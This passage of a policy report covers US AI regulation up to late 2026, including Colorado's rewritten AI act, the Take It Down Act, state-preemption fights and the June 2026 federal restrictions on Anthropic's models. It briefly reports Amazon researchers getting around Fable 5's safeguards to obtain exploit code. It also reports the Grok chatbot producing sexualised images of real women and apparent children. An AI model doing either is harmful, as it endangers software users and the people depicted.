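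Workday congratulated Polis on signing the act, which some other companies thought unworkable. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the bill could be traced to model legislation by an HR technology company. He also disliked the bill's weak enforcement and broad exemption for small businesses. Workday said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut, whose bill influenced Colorado's, but not with those in Colorado.

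Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular session in 2025. Polis put the changes back on the agenda that August, in a special session mainly about a $750 million budget gap. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* reported four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Consumer groups and the industry seemed to have a deal one Sunday night, but it had collapsed by the next morning. Robert Rodriguez, the act's main sponsor, blamed technology companies for backing out overnight, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the deal "fell short", according to Kiowa County Press. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor, thought the companies didn't want any liability. The legislature postponed the act to June 2026.

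On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's AI bias law. The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the law unconstitutionally made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law did exempt systems used only to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), joining the suit was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state AI law. Both sides asked for more time because legislators might replace the law, and a magistrate judge then suspended enforcement.

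They did so in May, in less than two weeks, using a framework from a group of business, labour and legal leaders that Polis had set up. The new act dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, along with the impact assessments and risk programmes. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), deployers must tell people when automated decision-making software is in use. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must describe the software's role within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing.

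Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2026) that "everybody lost and everybody won." A coalition of unions and consumer groups called the bill a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for it but thought it did "nowhere near enough" for people whose jobs or homes depend on software that nobody can explain.

Companies and consumer groups then argued about how the attorney general should implement even this weaker act. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year to comply after the final rules come out and complained that the state hadn't estimated the cost of compliance. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on the Chamber's behalf, makes the stronger objection that the draft rules presume software influenced a decision if a reviewer looked at its output and the outcome agreed with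 it. A careful reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently would then have to prove it. EPIC and two other advocacy groups worry instead that the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility.

The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Nobody in Colorado had been able to use either act in the two and a half years after Polis signed the first one.

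### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photos of her into nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Her family tried for months to get the images removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. In June 2024 Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

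The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Websites and apps that host users' posts must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Congress gave them a year to prepare and put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of enforcing the removal requirement.

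The act changed the law only modestly. Nearly every state already punished people for sharing real intimate photos without consent, so Congress was extending a familiar offence to deepfakes. Large platforms already had staff and software for removing illegal material, and Meta, Google, TikTok and X endorsed the bill. The act does not require AI developers to stop their models from producing fake nudes.

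The main opposition came from civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They warned that 48 hours was too short to check a complaint, so platforms would delete lawful material to be safe, and people could use false complaints to silence critics. Trump gave them some reason to worry when he told Congress that he planned to use the law himself. Their objections were serious, but they had less money and less local presence than the businesses that opposed Colorado's act.

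### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025 users of X found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would edit photos of real women to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January xAI limited the feature on X to paying users. Five days later, as governments threatened action, it said it would stop Grok's account on X from putting real people in revealing clothes, even for paying users.

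Britain responded fastest. Ofcom, the media regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Ministers brought into force a law, passed by Parliament the year before, that made it a crime to create such images, and they promised to ban tools designed to undress people in images. But Ofcom said it couldn't investigate images people made in Grok's separate app, because the Act didn't cover all chatbots.

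The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January to find out whether the company had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's image features. That spring the European Parliament and the EU's member states backed adding "nudification" tools to the AI Act's list of banned practices. Unlike the Take It Down Act, such a ban would apply to the AI systems themselves.

American officials were divided. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing the images. The Senate unanimously passed a bill to let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes. It had passed a similar bill in 2024, but the House never voted on that one. The Trump administration did much less. On the day Ofcom acted, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would operate on the Pentagon's networks.

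The Take It Down Act was of limited use in January. Platforms' duty to remove images didn't begin until May, and the act covers nudity and sexual acts, so it probably didn't apply to most of the bikini pictures. The scandal gave regulators in Britain and the EU an urgent case, but they could act within weeks mainly because legislators had given them power over large platforms years earlier.

### Data centres on the ballot

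Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, can harm their neighbours by pushing up electricity bills, using a lot of water for cooling and polluting the air if they burn gas on site. The evidence is strongest on electricity. In PJM, a power grid that covers all or part of 13 US states, the independent market monitor attributed to data centres $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost of keeping enough power stations available. Water use varies more, because it depends on the local climate and the cooling system.

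In a Gallup poll in March 2026, about seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area, more than opposed having a nuclear power station there. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that communities blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so the total overstates what opponents stopped for good.

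On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry lost nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Voters and local officials can therefore impose binding limits on some of the richest companies in the world, but only on their buildings. A town council can refuse permission to build, and a state utility commission can make a data centre pay for its own power lines. Neither has any authority over what an AI model may do or whether its developer tests it. Resolving the complaints wouldn't require such authority either, because a data centre that streamed films would have much the same effect on its neighbours' bills.

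Companies can also answer these complaints without changing their AI. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data centre called Project Blue, partly because it would use so much water in a desert. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, with a cooling system that needed much less water. In March 2026 large technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power their data centres need. If they keep it, they will resolve one of the main grievances without making frontier models any less dangerous.

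Local bans could still slow AI down if they made electricity and computing power scarce enough. But developers can build elsewhere, and people everywhere can use a model trained in Texas. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed safeguards on AI. The bill would use anger about data centres to get AI models regulated, which no local ballot measure can do.

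### Why some harms move lawmakers

| Feature | Algorithmic discrimination in Colorado | Sexual deepfakes | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Rarely, because people seldom learn why they were rejected | Yes | Usually a whole community |
| Clear culprit | Disputed between developers and deployers | The person who shared the image, or xAI | A named project on a known site |
| Cheap remedy | No, in the view of many businesses | Yes, for large platforms | Cheap for most residents, expensive for the developer |
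| Support in both parties | Broad only after legislators weakened the law | Nearly unanimous | Broad among the public |
| Result by December 2026 | A weaker law that hasn't started | A federal law and several investigations | Many local limits on building |

Advocates don't need an identifiable victim to win, since opponents of data centres have won without one, and Mobley's case shows that having one isn't enough. But victims do seem to influence what legislators talk about. When Polis signed the new Colorado act, the Senate president, James Coleman, described getting no reply to a job application, then getting the job after applying again under a different name, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The story is about prejudiced people, but Coleman used it to explain what software shouldn't do either.

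Support from both parties means less when it follows the weakening of a law, as it did in Colorado. Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records final votes of 28 to 7 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House for the original act. The weaker act passed by 34 to 1 and 57 to 6. Much of the agreement therefore seems to have come from removing what businesses disliked. Party still mattered, since the Trump administration attacked the original act as "woke DEI ideology", a charge that would not be plausible against removing fake nudes of schoolgirls.

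Whether there is a clear culprit explains all three cases better. It is obvious who wants to build a data centre, and xAI controlled Grok. When hiring software discriminates, the fault may lie with the developer, the employer or years of biased data, and the negotiators in Colorado spent much of their time on how to divide the liability. The new act allocates it by comparing each company's share of the fault, and limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or agreed to, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

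The cost to business explains the contrast between Colorado's law and the Take It Down Act well. X, which xAI bought in March 2025, had endorsed the Take It Down Act, which mostly required platforms to delete images. A year later xAI sued to avoid Colorado's law, which would have made it responsible for its models' effects on people's chances of getting a job. The chatbot laws that passed were also fairly cheap to follow, while Newsom vetoed the chatbot bill that would have been expensive.

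Residents can block a data centre even though this can cost a company billions, because they don't bear that cost. They give up some tax revenue and a few permanent jobs, while most of the profit would have gone elsewhere. A governor, however, has to think about the whole state's economy. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In Colorado, Polis had to consider the technology companies, banks, hospitals and employers that the AI act would affect, and many of them could reach him more easily than rejected job applicants could.

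## The fight over overriding state AI laws

Nearly all binding AI rules in America are state laws, and Congress could override them with one clause in a federal bill. Technology companies have been asking for such a clause since 2025. Opponents include bereaved parents, musicians, Republican governors, civil rights groups and researchers who fear AI could cause human extinction. They agree on little else, but by December 2026 they had stopped every attempt to pass it.

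### Why companies want one federal rule

The US Constitution lets federal laws override state laws, which is called preemption. How much this limits the states depends on what Congress writes. A federal floor, such as the federal minimum wage, sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling stops them from setting stricter rules. A moratorium can be harsher than either because it blocks state rules without replacing them with a federal rule.

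Companies say without preemption they will have to follow 50 sets of rules for a model that works the same way everywhere. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

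A small company selling hiring software in 20 states could reasonably worry about those numbers. The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws, because they apply mainly to a handful of very large developers and New York deliberately matched its law to California's. Opponents of preemption also point out that Congress has passed very little AI regulation, so overriding state laws could leave many subjects with no rules.

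### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a clause that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later admitted she hadn't known about the clause when she voted for the bill, and called it a violation of states' rights.

A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz's committee therefore made the ban a condition for receiving federal money. States that enforced AI rules would have lost access to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

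Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. David Sacks supported it from inside the White House. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among its opponents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued against it in the *New York Times*, calling a ten-year moratorium too blunt.

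Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, decided the outcome. Tennessee's music industry had already won a state law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Over the last weekend of June, Blackburn agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and artists' likenesses. But the exemption excluded laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics thought companies would use that phrase to attack any strong law. Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday evening and joined Maria Cantwell, Susan Collins and Ed Markey in proposing to delete the whole provision. At around 4:30 the next morning, 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, according to Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation*.

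The states' rights argument broadened the opposition because Republican governors could use it to oppose a measure that the White House wanted. Child safety and artists' rights mattered most at the decisive moment. Cruz had offered to exempt those two subjects to save the rest of the moratorium, which collapsed when Blackburn decided that the exemption wouldn't work. On the Senate floor, Blackburn praised the states for "protecting children in the virtual space" and for protecting entertainers, as quoted in Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

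Neither senator mentioned catastrophe in those remarks, although groups worried about extinction had campaigned against the moratorium. Those groups gained a great deal from its defeat. No state had a frontier safety law that July, and California might never have passed SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, if the law had cost the state federal money.

The margin overstates how much senators disliked preemption. Even Cruz voted to delete the provision, since opposing the deletion alone would have achieved nothing after Blackburn withdrew her support. A senator who rejected this moratorium could still support a shorter one or one with better exemptions. Before the year was over, Republicans were looking for another chance to pass preemption.

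### The December 2025 order

In November President Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders in Congress were already circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes.

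Parents who blamed chatbots or social media for their children's deaths travelled to Washington to oppose a clause in the defence bill that would have overridden state AI laws. On 1 December they projected the words "Don't Let AI Buy the Government" onto the National Gallery of Art, The Star reports. They also met staff of the Senate majority leader, John Thune, who wouldn't say whether Thune supported them, and other offices refused to see them. Negotiators left the clause out of the bill's final text, released in early December. The parents can't take sole credit, because many of the governors and attorneys general who had fought the earlier moratorium also opposed this clause.

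Trump then acted without Congress. The order he signed on 11 December, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), put pressure on states in several ways:

- A new Justice Department task force would do nothing except challenge state AI laws in court.
- States with "onerous" AI laws would lose some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
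- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, except those on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI. This exception limits only what the advisers could propose to Congress, although people often describe it as a broader exemption for child-safety laws. The order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. PACT, an advocacy group, called the order an insult to parents in *Trump’s AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*.

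A president can't repeal state laws, as Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC pointed out that week. The order could work only through lawsuits, money and intimidation, and its results were modest. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), states were regulating AI more than ever six months later. Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law after an industry group asked him to veto it.

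The FTC didn't publish its draft statement until July 2026. The agency argues that a state law against discriminatory outputs may force a model to give untrue answers, that these answers deceive customers, and that federal law therefore overrides the state law because it forbids deception. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the draft used Colorado's AI act as an example, though Colorado had replaced the act in May. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The first step of the FTC's argument is also weak, because a company can often make a hiring tool fairer by changing which data it uses, without making its output false.

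### Utah's attempt to join two causes

Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in Utah's House and a former Google executive, introduced HB 286 less than six weeks after Trump's order. The bill resembled SB 53 but added protections for children. According to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), large developers would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan and a child protection plan, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

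A Utah House committee approved the bill unanimously. But on 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that the bill was "unfixable" and went against the administration's AI agenda, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials also spoke to Fiefia several times and said that no amendment would satisfy them, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. PPC Land calls this the first known case of the White House intervening in a Republican legislature to stop an AI law.

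Fiefia tried to save the bill by telling the House about Adam Raine. "This was preventable," Fiefia said, arguing that OpenAI had rushed to beat a competitor when it released the chatbot Adam used, and had ignored its own safety procedures. The Raines' lawsuit makes similar allegations, which no court has ruled on. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that the majority leader, Casey Snider, then had the bill set aside and that the House never took a final vote.

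The Dossier's opinion piece *The AI Safety Racket*, the harshest account of the bill, argues that activists linked to effective altruism used children to "smuggle" frontier regulation into conservative states. It notes that Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 five days before he introduced the bill. Another sponsor, the Secure AI Project, hired a former Republican speaker of Utah's House as a lobbyist and paid for a poll showing that 91% of Republicans supported the bill. The project's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. The piece also points out that HB 286 applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that trained models above a certain computing threshold, which is a poor test of which developers might harm children.

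Much of this is true, and the last point is a good one. A small companion app could be far more dangerous to a lonely teenager than a frontier model, and HB 286 wouldn't have covered it. But smuggling implies concealment, and Fiefia began his own announcement, which Utah Policy reprinted as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, by saying that the bill would guard against "the most severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The bill would also have imposed a real duty that SB 53 doesn't, by requiring child protection plans. The Dossier overstates the funding network too. It traces Encode's money through the Future of Life Institute to Dustin Moskovitz, but the institute's largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

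Supporters answered that the bill's contents mattered more than the funders. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) described a modest bill that created no new agency or right to sue. Model Republic argued that the bill matched what Sacks had said he wanted from AI policy. The White House therefore seems to have opposed it on the principle that states shouldn't regulate frontier developers, however mildly.

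In the same session, a bill on companion chatbots and two on deepfakes kept advancing, according to News From The States. Child safety therefore protected bills that dealt only with visible harms, but not a frontier bill that also covered children. This is a warning for advocates who hope public anger about chatbots will help pass rules on catastrophic risk. It isn't conclusive, though, because the combined bill had won over the Utah legislators who first voted on it, and it failed when a president they supported told them to stop.

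### A shrinking override in Congress

In 2026 the White House and members of Congress proposed narrower forms of preemption, and the latest was barely preemption at all.

| Proposal | State rules it would override | State rules it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (June 2025) | Most rules specific to AI, for ten years, in states that wanted the broadband money | General laws that don't single out AI |
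| White House framework (March 2026) | Rules on AI development, and penalties on developers for what other people do with their models | General laws, including those that protect children |
| Great American AI Act, draft (June 2026) | Rules specifically on developing models, for three years | General laws, and rules on products already in use, such as companion chatbots |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents | Laws protecting minors, general laws, and rules for businesses that use AI |
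| FRONTIER Act, revised outline (November 2026) | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Rules that protect people more |

The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House's AI task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its preemption clause divided people who wanted regulation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed overriding the states. He said they had done "far more for Americans on issues like child safety" (ArcaMax). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away child-safety laws (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

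Those objections were only partly fair. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that the draft would have left laws on companion chatbots alone but could have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Steinhauser's group exists to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, but he defended the states by talking about children. This may have been good politics, although the laws most likely to be overridden were the ones about catastrophic risks.

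In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Three years is a long time to override state laws on a technology that changes this quickly, especially if Congress doesn't update its own rules in the meantime.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) states that the override was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. In return, the bill offered provisions that none of those laws had. The largest developers would have to hire government-licensed inspectors who could access their records at any time. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development,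 release or internal use for up to 90 days, and renew the order after a new finding.

This bill was a better deal for people who fear catastrophe than the moratorium, which had offered them nothing. They would have given up three transparency laws and the chance to seek tougher audits or incident rules from the states. In return, the federal government would have gained the power to stop a dangerous model, though one official would have decided whether to use it. Groups that cared mainly about children had little to lose, because the bill spared laws protecting minors. An override this narrow could have split the coalition that won in July 2025.

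Democrats then won control of Congress. On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. The timing suggests that she no longer needed to offer as much to Republicans or the industry, though the outline gives no reason for the change.

Even a floor could cause disputes. A state might, for example, require incident reports within a day but no audits, while federal law allowed three days and required annual audits. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might find the state law weaker and strike it down, while a court that compared them rule by rule would keep the state's deadline. At the end of November the outline had no published bill text, so nobody could tell which comparison a court would have to make.

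As of early December 2026, no federal statute or court ruling had overridden a state AI law. The Justice Department's only known suit, over Colorado's act, had produced no decision on whether the act was legal. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, even if the new Congress adopts a federal standard. If that standard set only a minimum, the industry would get a national rule but still face the stricter state laws that made it want preemption.

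### Campaign money

The industry's main group for influencing elections was Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, weeks after the moratorium failed. Its donors include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing legislators who push them. The group followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. The following summer, Congress passed a law that the cryptocurrency industry wanted.

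The side that favours regulation had less money but spent it faster. By late June 2026, groups such as Public First Action, which Anthropic helps to fund, had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from Leading the Future and its allies, according to Fortune (2026). Companies were funding both sides, and Fortune concluded that they had got very little in return across 35 elections.

Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's most prominent target. He ran in a crowded Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First Action spent around $11 million supporting him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg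 gave $10 million to support a rival, Micah Lasher. Outside groups spent over $39 million in total, according to Gothamist.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to the unofficial count in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). In a race that close, $8 million of attacks might have made the difference. But more AI money went to supporting Bores than to opposing him, and Lasher also had millions of dollars from Bloomberg and the retiring congressman's support. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against reading the result as a simple victory for the industry. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the district chose one supporter of AI regulation over another. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had reason to want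 to believe this after losing, but the race did make him nationally known.

Leading the Future became more cautious in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge found that the super PAC had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and that its network had $34 million left at its latest report. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to closely contested general election races. A network that mostly supports candidates in safe seats can claim a high success rate without changing any results. Sledge also traced more than $30 million that Leading the Future had sent through new Delaware companies, a practice that one watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules.

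None of this spending had visibly changed policy by December. Congress hadn't passed preemption, and the override in its main bill had become much narrower since the summer of 2025. State legislatures kept passing AI laws throughout the campaign. The money may have had effects that nobody can count, such as discouraging legislators who saw what happened to Bores from introducing bills. It may also affect policy later, since candidates who accepted help in 2026 will vote on preemption in 2027.

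Lobbying people already in office was cheaper and achieved more. Companies got the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases removed six months before Bores faced the voters, because Governor Hochul insisted on the removal. HB 286 had passed its first committee with no votes against it, but the White House helped stop it with a one-sentence letter.

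## The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

In February 2026 the White House helped stop a Utah bill that would have required AI developers to publish safety plans. Four months later it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, then got OpenAI to delay the general release of another. Officials acted because of what the models could do, although nobody had reported an attack that used them. This episode is the clearest case so far of a demonstrated capability leading to a binding limit.

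### What officials learned in April

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. In the company's tests, Mythos found hidden software flaws faster and in greater numbers than any existing tool or human team, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", RTÉ reports. Attackers use such flaws to break into banks and hospitals, but defenders who find them first can fix them. Anthropic therefore gave the model to a small group of vetted organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing.

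That same day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. The officials' information came largely from Anthropic, which had been discussing the model's abilities with the government. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions".

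Ten days later, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Axios reported. The government was then in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to declare the company a "supply chain risk" in their dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models.

### A voluntary order

Officials disagreed about how to respond. Pete Hegseth and other security hawks wanted above all to keep the technology away from China, according to TechCentral.ie, while Bessent and Wiles wanted companies to volunteer early access to new models. Trump was about to sign an order for voluntary early access in May, but called it off. David Sacks, who had left his White House post, had told the president that voluntary vetting would turn into a licensing regime, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Politico.

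Trump signed a slightly weaker version on 2 June. The main change was that the government would see models up to 30 days early instead of 90, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things:

- a classified test of how well AI models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which ones were "covered frontier models"
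- a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government those models before giving them to anyone else, and choose with officials which "trusted partners" would get them next

The order also created a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Under one clause, none of the provisions on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence.

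The test was limited to hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could evade human control, wouldn't count as covered unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to vetted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either version without a licence. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both versions for everybody. The company later added that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

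Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' disagreement about how much this mattered. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that other companies' models could also find.

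Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it asked eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, to write the same demonstration, and all of them could. Other researchers can check that claim, which makes it more credible than Sacks's description, though Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem.

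The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, computing power for official testers' research, and staff to work alongside the testers.

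Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 models would go only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for this, but nobody has reported that they ordered it. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials reportedly approved a general release on 8 July.

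### Whether using a model is an export

Export control law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a private "is informed" letter. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its letter to Anthropic cited two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

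The second ground fits the letter badly, because the letter applied to every foreigner, including Canadians. A more basic problem is that people who use Fable 5 receive answers but no copy of the model. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

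Commerce might reply that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can train their own models on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out its source code. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology. This theory is better, but the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

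A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have decided whether the department had the power to impose them.

### Licensing without a licence

Adam Conner argues that no single step the administration took amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Conner made the case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In October the legal site Lawfare published his *The Many Open Questions* (2026), whose full title calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system".

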